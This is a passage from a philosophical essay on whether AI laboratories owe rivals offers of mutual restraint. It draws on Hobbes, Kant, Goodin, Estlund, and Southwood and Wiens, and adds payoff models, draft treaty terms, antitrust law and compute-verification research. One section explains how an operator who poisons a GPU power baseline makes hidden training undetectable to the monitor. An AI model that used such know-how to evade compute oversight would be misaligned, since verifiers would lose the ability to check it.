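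Hobbes had little faith in agreements that nobody can enforce. He wrote that whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy", because promises are too weak to restrain ambition and greed, and any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void. A power that can compel both sides removes this excuse, because the suspicion is then no longer reasonable. Congress could bind all American laboratories by law, so a laboratory that is afraid to go first has a reason to support such a law, as Amodei did in November. No government can compel both an American laboratory and a Chinese one, and verification is only a partial substitute because it can reveal cheating but cannot punish it.

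Some of his other laws concern the terms of a peace. Nobody may reserve a right that he wouldn't let everyone else keep, and nobody may judge his own case. A proposal that let the leading laboratory keep a more capable model than anyone else could build would break the first of these, and one that let the proposer decide whether the others had complied would break the second. A rival could reject either proposal and still be willing to accept fair terms, so a laboratory that cites a refusal should first check whether its own terms were fair.

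### Kant and the burden of proof

Kant applied his demand for proof of impossibility to peace. In the 1790s, he argued that reason forbids war absolutely, and that people therefore have a duty to work for lasting peace even if the evidence gives them no reason to expect it. He didn't require anyone to believe that peace would come.

Hobbes lets people stop looking for peace when they lose hope of it, and Kant only when they can demonstrate that it is impossible. Most informed pessimism about China falls between the two. McGuire gave serious reasons for expecting AI talks to fail, but they concerned what Chinese officials believed at the time, and he thought those beliefs would change if Chinese companies fell far behind. His reasons may justify low hopes for the next few years, but they don't demonstrate that agreement is impossible.

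Kant thought complete and perpetual peace was unattainable because a union of all nations would grow too large to govern or to protect its members, and would split into blocs that fought each other again. He concluded that states ought instead to move closer to peace, because they can always do that, for instance by joining a voluntary congress that any member may leave. A laboratory that thinks a worldwide pause is hopeless could similarly conclude that it ought to pursue a ban on AI-made pathogens, which Amodei ranked as the most feasible agreement.

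Hardly anyone can prove that a political aim is impossible, so if every worthwhile aim remained a duty until someone did, people would have far more duties than they could attend to. Kant avoids this problem by applying his standard only to aims that reason already commands. He was sure that peace was one, but people dispute whether mutual restraint in AI is another. Trump wanted the United States to win, and Danny Sawyer of Google feared that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Kant's argument is a reason for people who already accept the aim not to give it up, but it doesn't show why others should adopt it.

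Kant's argument also does not specify the means. A laboratory could work for restraint by funding research on verification or talking privately to officials, without ever publishing an offer. The argument therefore supports a duty to make offers only if offers are among the better means available.

### Two laboratories that blame each other

Suppose an American laboratory and its main Chinese competitor each announce that they would slow down if the other did, but that the other refuses. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012) that a person's own unwillingness never excuses him from doing what he ought to do. The unwillingness of others can excuse him from his part in a joint venture that they all ought to undertake, but only if he is genuinely willing to do his part if they do theirs. So when everyone is unwilling, nobody can use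 the others as an excuse.

Whether a laboratory has an excuse therefore depends on what it would do if the other agreed. If the American laboratory would restrain itself and the Chinese one would not, only the American one has an excuse. If neither would, neither has an excuse, because the refusal each complains of makes no difference to its own conduct.

Both laboratories may also be willing to restrain themselves while each wrongly believes the other is not. In that case, there is no unwillingness for either to cite as an excuse, and a message could correct their mistaken beliefs. From the outside, two willing laboratories look just like two unwilling ones, since in both cases each races and blames the other. A specific offer helps to tell the cases apart, because a laboratory that is only pretending to be willing has to worry that its rival will accept.

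Goodin requires willingness, which a laboratory could have without announcing it. Taken literally, his principle would excuse a silent laboratory from restraint as long as its rival was truly unwilling. But silence makes it more likely that the rival will stay unwilling, or will wrongly assume that nobody else is interested. If laboratories ought to undertake restraint together, it is hard to see how one of them could justify letting it fail because it never sent a letter proposing it. This seems to be the best way to derive a duty to make offers from Goodin's principle. The argument depends on offers being easy to make, and on restraint being something that all the laboratories ought to undertake together.

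That last assumption also matters for judging what the companies wrote in 2026. In November Amodei called a full pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Someone who would not want a pause even if every rival agreed isn't willing in Goodin's sense, so he cannot excuse himself by saying that rivals would refuse. He would have to argue that nobody ought to pause. Amodei did argue something like that, and his case for pacing is separate.

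David Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, argues more generally against treating "will not" as "cannot". Estlund, a political philosopher at Brown University, defends theories of justice that set standards no society is ever likely to meet. He imagines Bill, who dumps his rubbish and pleads that he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. The plea is silly, because Bill has no phobia or compulsion and nothing else prevents him from stopping. Nina and Kim line up behind him with the same plea, and even if the whole human race joined them, nobody would have a better excuse.

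A company that defends itself by saying that everyone in the industry is racing makes the same excuse. The comparison is imperfect, because Bill can take his rubbish to the kerb whatever Nina does, but no laboratory can produce mutual restraint alone.

Estlund describes a case closer to the laboratories' position. A patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, then stitches the wound. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Both doctors are going golfing, and each would go whether or not the other attended to the patient. They seem to have wronged the patient. Yet Slice shouldn't cut, because nobody will stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch, so neither seems to have failed in an individual obligation.

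Estlund's solution is a kind of requirement that falls on no particular agent, which he calls a Plural Requirement. Applied to the two laboratories, it would have three parts:

- if the American laboratory restrains itself, the Chinese one has an obligation to do so;
- if the Chinese laboratory restrains itself, the American one has an obligation to do so;
- it ought to be the case that both restrain themselves.

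While both laboratories are racing, neither of the first two conditions applies. Something is morally wrong, but neither laboratory has an obligation to stop. This seems much more lenient than Goodin's view, under which neither has an excuse. But the two views may be compatible. Slice shouldn't cut a patient whom nobody will sew up, but Patch's golfing is a poor excuse for Slice, who would have gone golfing anyway. Hobbes could say that Slice acts correctly but has the wrong desires.

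In Estlund's example, neither doctor considers calling the other. Estlund stipulates that Patch would play golf even if Slice were operating, but he doesn't say what Patch would do if Slice called first and asked him to help. Unlike cutting alone, calling would not harm the patient if Patch refused, so Slice's reason not to cut is not a reason not to call. An offer of restraint is like the call, provided it commits the laboratory to nothing until the other side accepts.

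A laboratory that would cheat on an agreement perhaps shouldn't propose one. Estlund considers a professor who ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. He won't write it even if he accepts, so arguably he ought to decline. Estlund's *Replies to critics* (2020) makes the same point about institutions, arguing that a requirement to build them and comply with them doesn't imply a requirement to build them. But the laboratory deserves no credit for staying silent. It ought to propose an agreement and keep it, and any duty to stay silent arises only because it wouldn't keep it.

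The same reply to critics draws a comparison with saving for retirement. A man who has been careless with money should save more now, but he also should have saved more from the beginning. Likewise, racing might be the right response to rivals who race, but that would not make the race acceptable. Estlund argues for keeping both judgments because the alternative has a repugnant result. If justice were only what people should do given everyone's expected failings, institutions designed to cope with vicious and widespread racism would count as fully just.

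### A game in which restraint depends on trust

Estlund's doctors have no hope of moving each other. Laboratories might, and a simple game helps to show when. Axios described their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but it may instead be an assurance game, in which each player would sooner share restraint than race ahead of a rival who holds back. With illustrative payoffs, the laboratory's first and its rival's second, the game looks like this:

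| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Laboratory races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let q be the probability, in the laboratory's opinion, that its rival will restrain itself. The expected payoffs are:

restrain: 4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q

race: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Restraint is better when 4q > 2 + q, or when q is above two-thirds. A laboratory that thinks its rival is 50% likely to hold back expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both stop. If an offer raises its estimate to 75%, it expects 3 from restraint and 2.75 from racing, and it should accept. A credible offer can therefore change what a laboratory does by changing what it expects its rival to do, even if its preferences stay the same.

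An offer that raises the estimate from 20% to 40% has no visible effect, because 40% is still below the threshold. But it brings the rival closer to the threshold, so a later offer doesn't have to raise the estimate as much.

In a prisoner's dilemma this would not work. Suppose that racing ahead of a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing then yields 2 + 3q, which is more than 4q for every q, so the laboratory would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. To restore the assurance game, someone would have to impose a penalty of 2 on whoever races alone, which is roughly the job Hobbes gave to government.

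Whether the laboratories are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much they would value winning. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, compared runaway AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction, and Axios quoted him as saying that survival depends on coordination. Anyone who believes that has little reason to want to win, since the disaster would harm the winner too. But there are also strong incentives to compete. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on AI, and Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Two laboratories whose leaders are frightened may therefore be in an assurance game while their governments are in a prisoner's dilemma.

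Even in the assurance game, a bare announcement should do little to persuade a rival. A laboratory that secretly plans to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if the rival races, so it would announce restraint too. Rivals can work this out, so they will give more weight to steps that a bluffing laboratory would avoid. Embedded evaluators are a better example than a short delay in training, because an evaluator with access like an employee's might notice a secret race. Verification would help even more. If each laboratory could quickly see whether the other had stopped, and could start again if it hadn't, neither would be stuck for long with a payoff of 0. Each would then be choosing roughly between 4 and 2, and the exact value of q would matter much less.

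In the game, two racing laboratories are each making the best reply to the other, so neither would gain by stopping alone. Woodard (2017), in *Three Conceptions of Group-Based Reasons*, discusses a simpler version called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose Hi or Lo. They do best if both choose Hi, next best if both choose Lo, and worst if their choices differ. If both choose Lo, and we judge each person's choice only by the difference it makes, then neither has made a mistake, although both could have done better.

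Woodard thinks that people also have reasons to do their part in the best pattern of action open to a group, even when the others won't do theirs, as long as the others could. His example is Sereeta, who votes for the party she thinks best while knowing that its candidate will lose. If he is right, a laboratory has some reason to restrain itself even when a rival is sure to race. But other reasons can outweigh this one, and a drop from 2 to 0 is a large loss. Woodard's reasons might more easily support making an offer, which requires little sacrifice. He admits that Hi-Lo doesn't prove such reasons exist, and many philosophers deny that they do. The case for making an offer doesn't need them as long as the offer has some chance of changing what a rival does.

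### When a small chance is enough

That chance can probably be quite small. In *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, Southwood and Wiens call an outcome "manifestly unattainable" only if people know they are certain to miss it, even if they try and don't give up. On most accounts, an outcome can be infeasible even if there is a low chance of achieving it by a fluke. An agreement with China might well be infeasible in this weaker sense.

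The rule for such cases is the one that the futility objection used when it fell back on costs: make the offer if p × V, the added chance of agreement times its value, exceeds the expected cost C. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agreement is worth 1,000. The offer costs 1 in time and trouble, and carries a 5% risk of a setback that would cost 40. Then:

C = 1 + (0.05 × 40) = 3

p must exceed 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

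An offer that adds one chance in 300 is then worth making. Nobody knows the real figures, so seeing how the answer changes with them is more informative.

| Illustrative assumptions | Break-even value of p |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.3% |
| The agreement is worth only 100 | 3% |
| The risk of the setback is 50% | 2.1% |
| The offer also cuts the chance of an equally good later agreement by one percentage point | 1.3% |

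The obvious worry is that arguments of this form could justify anything. A stranger promises to prevent the end of the world in return for a small payment. If the world is worth a billion and the payment is 3, paying him makes sense whenever the chance that he will keep his promise is better than three in a billion, and it is hard to be that sure he is lying. Philosophers call it fanaticism to follow such reasoning wherever it leads, and most people think the reasoning has gone wrong somewhere if it leads to paying him.

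But a 0.3% chance is large enough to take seriously. A patient would want to hear about a one-in-333 risk of dying on the operating table, and a surgeon who called it zero would be wrong. The estimate can also rest on evidence, such as the American chief executives' agreement in principle or the Chinese official statements that MIRI collected, whereas the stranger offers only his word. The evidence doesn't settle the exact number, though. One well-informed person might think that an offer adds 0.05% and another that it adds 2%, and the rule would then lead them to opposite conclusions.

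Nor do enormous stakes automatically favour making the offer, because they magnify its possible harm as well. Let d be the amount by which the offer reduces the chance of an equally good agreement later. With the other costs still at 3, the condition becomes:

p × V > 3 + (d × V), or p > 3/V + d

As V grows, 3/V approaches zero while d stays the same. So when the stakes are vast, the laboratory has to ask whether its offer raises the chance of agreement now more than it lowers the chance later. McGuire and Lifland disagree about roughly this question. The case for paying the stranger is weak by the same test, since nobody has any evidence that paying him is more likely to save the world than to endanger it.

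The rule doesn't support gestures that require a large sacrifice either. If stopping alone meant a loss of 300 on the same scale, it would have to add 30 percentage points to the chance of agreement, and few people believe that it would. A small chance of agreement justifies making offers only as long as they require little sacrifice.

Showing that an offer is worth making doesn't show that a laboratory has a duty to make it. People usually recognise such a duty when helping takes very little effort and someone else could lose a great deal, which is why a passer-by who sees an accident has to call an ambulance. If advanced AI is as dangerous as several of the laboratories' own leaders say, a laboratory has the same kind of duty to offer restraint. But for someone who thinks slowing down would do more harm than good, V is negative, and a better chance of agreement makes the offer worse.

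The same test applies to next year's offer, with a new value of p. Repeating an offer word for word after rivals have studied and rejected it may well add less than 0.3%. An offer with a working method of verification, or one that reaches a rival under new leadership, could add a good deal more.

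## The view that the duty becomes one of preparing for a later agreement

A laboratory waiting for a better moment to make its next offer can't assume that the moment will arrive by itself. When Anthropic offered in June to hold back if others verifiably did, nobody had the means to verify that they had. In a July statement quoted by Fortune, the employees wrote more generally that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the frontier. One response is that a laboratory that can't yet get an agreement should work to make one possible.

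### Duties to change what is possible

The political philosopher Pablo Gilabert has developed this idea most fully. In *Justice and Feasibility* (2017), he separates hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, from soft ones, such as institutions and political culture. A hard constraint cancels any duty to achieve what it rules out. A soft constraint only makes success less likely, and people can often change it. They may then have a dynamic duty to change present circumstances so that a goal now out of reach becomes achievable, and then to achieve it. Gilabert's historical example is the workers who first campaigned for the vote and then used it to press for minimum pay and safer workplaces.

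Southwood and Wiens illustrate the two parts of such a duty with a woman who earns too little to give Oxfam $1,000 a month. She might have a duty to find a better-paid job and then give the money. If she never looks for such a job, she breaks the dynamic duty, even though she never had a plain duty to give $1,000. She also breaks the dynamic duty if she gets the job but keeps the money.

Dynamic duties lapse when no feasible step would ever make the goal achievable. Southwood and Wiens imagine a woman whom a repressive government will stone to death in twelve hours. No appeal will persuade the government, and any rescue attempt would trigger her immediate execution. Nobody can create circumstances in which saving her is possible, so nobody has a dynamic duty to save her.

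The futility objection assumes that an essential rival will refuse however long the laboratory persists. If the rival would still refuse after years of research and diplomacy, an agreement is unattainable in the full sense, and the laboratory has no dynamic duty to prepare for one either. But people who call an agreement with China unattainable usually mean that China would refuse one now. McGuire thought that Chinese officials would change their minds if their companies fell far behind. On that view, their refusal is a soft constraint, meaning one that can change over time.

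No laboratory can bring about mutual restraint by itself, however well it prepares, so its dynamic duty has to be more modest than the Oxfam donor's. The laboratory should remove the obstacles it can, then propose or accept an agreement and keep it. A low chance of success doesn't cancel such a duty. In one of Gilabert's examples, a psychopath will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck. You still have a duty to draw a card, even though your chance is only one in 52.

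### Agreed triggers

Readiness consists of the technical, legal and diplomatic tools that let willing parties make an agreement quickly. One is a trigger, a measurable event that obliges the parties to slow down. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out in June that the industry had no agreed thresholds and no body with the authority to apply them.

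*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, relies on tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. The developers resume after meeting defined safety thresholds. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. That agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't settle the difficult question of how dangerous a capability must be to justify a pause.

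In November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, data that laboratories rarely share.

Kaplan also saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could presumably obey a loss limit and still make its models far more capable in that stage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other candidates: how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the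 company divides its computing power. The first is closest to what worries people about recursive self-improvement. No two laboratories have yet agreed to slow down at a specific level of any of these measures.

### Verification of training and computing use

Outsiders can already learn a good deal about a company that cooperates. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR extensive access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might have helped other developers. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Readers who trust METR can still learn something from such an assessment, but a rival that distrusts METR cannot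 check its reasoning.

An agreement that includes China would need evidence that both sides can verify, and most proposals would get it from computer chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) review eight proposals and divide verification into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect monitoring to be technically possible, because inspectors can have a facility's power cut if they remain unsure what it is doing. Tracking also looks workable, because very few companies can make the necessary parts and machines. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines.

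Finding hidden chips is much harder. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a search by the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could find more. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that developers may need less computing power over time to build dangerous models, and inspectors would then have to search many more buildings.

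At known sites, the verifier also has to tell permitted work from forbidden training. Total power use isn't enough to do this, because a climate simulation can look like AI training. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that software could classify workloads when cloud companies cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested the software against deliberate evasion.

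Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the current it drew while doing its declared work. The method raised an alarm whenever the current departed from this baseline. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An earlier method that Kimpson describes, which learned from examples of training, caught only 43% of the training under one disguise it hadn't seen before.

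These results are impressive, but they come from one chip running a very small model, against an operator who did not adapt his tricks to the detector. The method also has a serious weakness, because it depends on an honest baseline and the operator controls the chip while the verifier records that baseline. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, which amounts to a minute and a half of cheating in half an hour. The monitor then stopped detecting one of the hidden training runs entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

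Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to monitor the cables instead. Their device would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data, for everything entering or leaving a data centre. The verifier would keep the hashes and later demand the matching data for a random sample, which a secure facility would check without showing the verifier any secrets. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that k random checks catch at least one is:

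1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

That chance is about 96% if one record in a thousand is false and 3,200 checks are made. The design also doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, which is an advantage for an agreement between the United States and China. But so far it is only a specification. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. A large AI company could easily afford that, so building the demonstration is a good example of what a dynamic duty might require now.

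### Draft treaty text

If diplomats suddenly became willing to negotiate, they could start from a complete draft that MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would build up to the full agreement in stages. The full agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The parties would register existing chips, track new ones and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

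Much of the draft agreement adapts older treaties. It gives a state five days to answer a request for clarification, rather than the ten allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention, because AI moves faster. Any party could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the parties would review the whole agreement every three years.

Scher and colleagues thought their scheme would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time, but they admitted that the political will did not exist. Some of the scheme's terms would make that political will harder to create. Its upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Article XII would let a party sabotage or bomb another country's AI facilities as a last resort. A government that was open to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement might well reject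 these terms. The draft is therefore most useful as a source of clauses on inspections and disputes that negotiators could reuse in a narrower agreement.

### Contact between laboratories and antitrust law

The laboratories still have to talk to one another. A letter dated 4 September and published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged them to set up a pacing framework immediately, "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". So far, Pachocki and Kaplan have held their exchange in public posts. This is slow, but a company's lawyers may prefer it to a private meeting.

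Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as such an agreement, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

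The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. If each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who can trigger pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal pact is the riskiest. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that an agreement exists.

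A public safety defense might not help. Felstead recounts that an association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat catastrophic AI risk differently, but the company would have to litigate for years to find out, and it could owe triple damages if it lost.

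In September Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. On the 18th, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement among competitors. If that theory succeeded, even answering a rival's essay could be legally risky. Making an offer also carries some risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies for inviting competitors to collude on prices, even when the competitors did not accept.

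For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust specialists about a waiver. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead had taken a similar position in June. He opposed a general exemption, which could become cover for ordinary collusion, and wanted the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety agreement. He thought a statute requiring companies to stop would be the cleanest solution, because companies obeying it would not be conspiring, but he considered one unlikely in the near term.

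Antitrust law is a soft constraint in Gilabert's sense, and a laboratory can address it lawfully. American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition between them. A laboratory whose lawyers forbid it to negotiate a pause with OpenAI can still join OpenAI in asking Congress to require one.

### How seismologists prepared for a nuclear test ban

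Scientists have prepared for an arms control agreement long before governments were willing to make it. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, acting on a Swedish proposal, set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their seismic records to detect underground nuclear explosions. Its mandate barred it from judging whether the system would be good enough to verify a test ban. Governments that didn't want a ban could therefore send scientists without conceding anything.

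American, Soviet and British negotiators discussed a nuclear test ban from 1977 to 1980 without concluding one, and in 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to resume the talks, but the seismologists kept working. In a two-month trial in 1984, stations in 37 countries exchanged basic measurements, such as when a tremor arrived, over the network used by weather services. A second trial in 1991 added full recordings of the ground's movement, which experimental data centres combined into shared bulletins. The third began in January 1995, with a prototype international data centre near Washington.

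By then the Cold War was over, and governments had been negotiating a ban since January 1994. The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The negotiators could build on a partly working system, and the network they designed grew out of the third trial. The preparation was incomplete, because they also wanted sensors for sound waves in the sea and air and for radioactive particles, which the seismologists had not worked on. But they did not have to spend another decade learning how to share seismic data.

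The treaty is still not in force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its monitoring network operates anyway, and in 2006 it detected North Korea's first nuclear test. The seismologists' work made a treaty easier to write and cheating easier to detect, but it could not make governments ratify.

Some of this carries over to AI. Technical groups can make progress even when their governments barely talk to each other, and a narrow mandate may help. But other countries can detect an underground explosion without the tester's cooperation, and a training run sends no comparable signal across borders. Inspectors would therefore need much more access to a data centre than seismologists needed to a test site. The group also worked for almost twenty years before the treaty, and the nuclear powers carried out several hundred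 more tests in that time.

### Preparation as postponement

A company could keep racing for years while it funds verification research and describes that research as its contribution. The Next Web raised this objection to Anthropic in June, noting that a laboratory that wants the industry to agree on when to stop also keeps building until the industry agrees. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a blunter comment that Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made in July about the employees who had asked Washington for tools: "They could just stop." As an argument for stopping alone, this ignores the rivals who would carry on. It is a better argument against waiting to negotiate, because developers can discuss terms before verification tools exist.

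Gilabert imagines people who want to reach a distant goal and can now take only one of two steps. The first is better in itself, but only the second can lead to the goal, so the second may be the right choice. He warns, however, that the second step may persist instead of giving way to the goal, or may lead to a catastrophe. For a laboratory, the first step might be a modest agreement now, and the second might be several years of preparation for a stronger one. If the preparation never ends, or a dangerous system is built first, the laboratory would have done better to take the modest agreement.

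Time matters more for AI than it did for nuclear tests. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, it would double six times during two years of preparation, a 64-fold increase. Scher and colleagues add that chips will spread and supply chains will loosen, so verification may become harder while people are perfecting it. A mediocre verification method available next year could be more useful than an excellent one that arrives after dangerous training has moved to small, hidden clusters.

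Some agreements may also need very little preparation. AI Futures Project argued in its August post *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could already require American companies to pace development with "essentially no further preparation", although preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. A reader objected that no law gave the government such power. Even if the reader was right, the government would need Congress to act, and more research on chips would not change that.

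Genuine preparation therefore has to aim at particular terms and have an endpoint. A laboratory could name the tests that a verification method must pass, set a date for them, and say publicly what it will propose if the method passes. It helps to ask what the laboratory would do if all the tools were finished tomorrow. Amodei has asked for a speed limit but calls a full pause undesirable, so by his own account work on verifying a speed limit would prepare for something he wants, while work on verifying a pause would not.

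### Whether preparing replaces the offer

Suppose that w is the chance that the essential parties become willing to agree, and r is the chance that willing parties manage to produce a working agreement in time. The chance of an agreement is then w × r. Preparation mainly raises r, while an offer mainly raises w. With invented numbers:

| | No offer (w = 10%) | Offer (w = 12%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Unready (r = 10%)** | 1% | 1.2% |
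| **Ready (r = 50%)** | 5% | 6% |

The offer adds 0.2 percentage points if the parties are unready and 1 point if they are ready. On the illustrative figures used earlier, an offer had to add 0.3 points to be worth making. So a laboratory might be right to prepare first and hold back its offer until that preparation makes the offer worthwhile. If w is zero and nothing can raise it, both columns fall to zero and the dynamic duty lapses.

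An offer can also be part of the preparation. Engineers can't design a compliance test until somebody specifies the terms, and Pachocki's proposal of a loss limit led Kaplan to publish data within weeks. Sweden, which had proposed the seismologists' group, also put forward draft test ban treaties in 1977, 1983 and 1991, all before the talks that produced the 1996 treaty began. The scientists did not have to endorse those drafts. A laboratory could divide the work in the same way, with its executives proposing terms while its researchers cooperate quietly with foreign colleagues. If a public offer would endanger that cooperation, the laboratory has a reason to delay the offer, but only while the danger lasts.

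A dynamic duty also requires a laboratory to propose restraint once the preparation is done. A laboratory that helps to build the tools for an agreement and then never proposes one is like a woman who takes a better-paid job in order to give more and then keeps the money. American laboratories may be close to the point where they should propose restraint to one another, because their leaders already accept pacing in principle, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators. They could propose a specific limit now, through Congress if their lawyers insist. An agreement with China needs much more preparation.

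## The view that an offer is owed for what it expresses

Preparing for a later agreement makes sense only if one might come. But even if a laboratory knew its rivals would refuse this year's terms and every later version, it might still have a duty to make the offer because of what the offer would express.

Southwood and Wiens defend a duty of this kind with their case of the woman condemned to be stoned, who everybody knows cannot be saved. Many people would still feel that they must not give up on her. They would lobby their own governments, organise protests and write to the officials responsible, because doing less would mean acquiescing in the injustice. Yet if duties never demand what is plainly unattainable, nobody can have a duty to save her. The puzzle is that morality is too lax if people have no duty towards her rescue, but too harsh if they have a duty to rescue her.

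They propose a duty to pursue her rescue, which people can fulfil without rescuing her. But it is hard to say what pursuing a hopeless end consists of.

### Why more familiar duties do not fit

Southwood and Wiens reject the obvious candidate, a duty to try, for a reason close to Gardner's. A person who tries to save the woman intends to give her at least some chance, and it is irrational to intend this while knowing that she has none. The intention might still do some good. For example, a writer who is certain to miss a deadline may be less late if he sets out to meet it. But this only gives him a reason to want the intention, and he couldn't rationally form the intention for that reason.

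A duty to get as close as possible to the goal doesn't fit either, because nothing within anyone's power comes close to saving the woman. People who settle for an approximation may also have given up on the original goal. For example, a laboratory that settles for a ban on AI-made pathogens may do a great deal of good, but it has given up on a pause.

It is also not enough to speak of doing one's part, since whether that is worth doing often depends on other people. If one of two house painters has left without picking up a brush, the other has no reason to go on mixing the paint. The duty not to give up on the woman doesn't seem to depend on who else joins in. As before, a dynamic duty lapses in her case.

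### Devotion to an end that one will not reach

Southwood and Wiens propose a duty to devote oneself to the end, and devotion has three conditions. The first is to value achieving the end, which doesn't require intending to achieve it. Someone who has dropped a friend's first edition of *Middlemarch* into the sea can think it very important to return the book without intending to.

The second condition is that the person acts because of that value. A man who wants to lose ten kilograms but goes to the gym every day only because it shows the cricket is not devoted to losing weight.

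The third is to do things that one believes would help if the end were feasible. Suppose someone who wants to repair a failing relationship writes a poem about its happier days, knowing that it will only remind his partner how much worse things have become. The poem may be a moving tribute, but he isn't devoting himself to repairing the relationship by writing it.

Whether such devotion can be a duty when the end is hopeless depends on the kind of value at stake. Promoting a value means bringing about more of what is valuable, or making it more likely. For example, a head of department promotes harmony when she organises social events so that her colleagues quarrel less. Honouring a value means recognising and respecting it in one's conduct. A father who looks after his daughter and encourages her talents honours the value of her flourishing, whatever else he achieves by it.

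Southwood and Wiens argue that reasons to promote a value never require devotion to a hopeless end. If ending factory farming is impossible, getting rid of the cruellest practices instead is a perfectly good response to the reasons people have to reduce animal suffering. Reasons to honour a value are different because they can require pursuing an end that is hopeless. The stoning treats the woman as though she didn't matter, and respecting her as a person may require acting to save her. Holding a vigil or affirming her humanity on social media would fall short, since neither would help to free her even if her release were possible.

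### Whether restraint is something to honour

The usual reason for wanting mutual restraint in AI is to make a catastrophe less likely. A laboratory can also do that in other ways, such as safety research or a narrower agreement, so in this respect mutual restraint is more like ending factory farming than like saving the woman. If this were the only reason for restraint, the duty of devotion would not require a hopeless offer.

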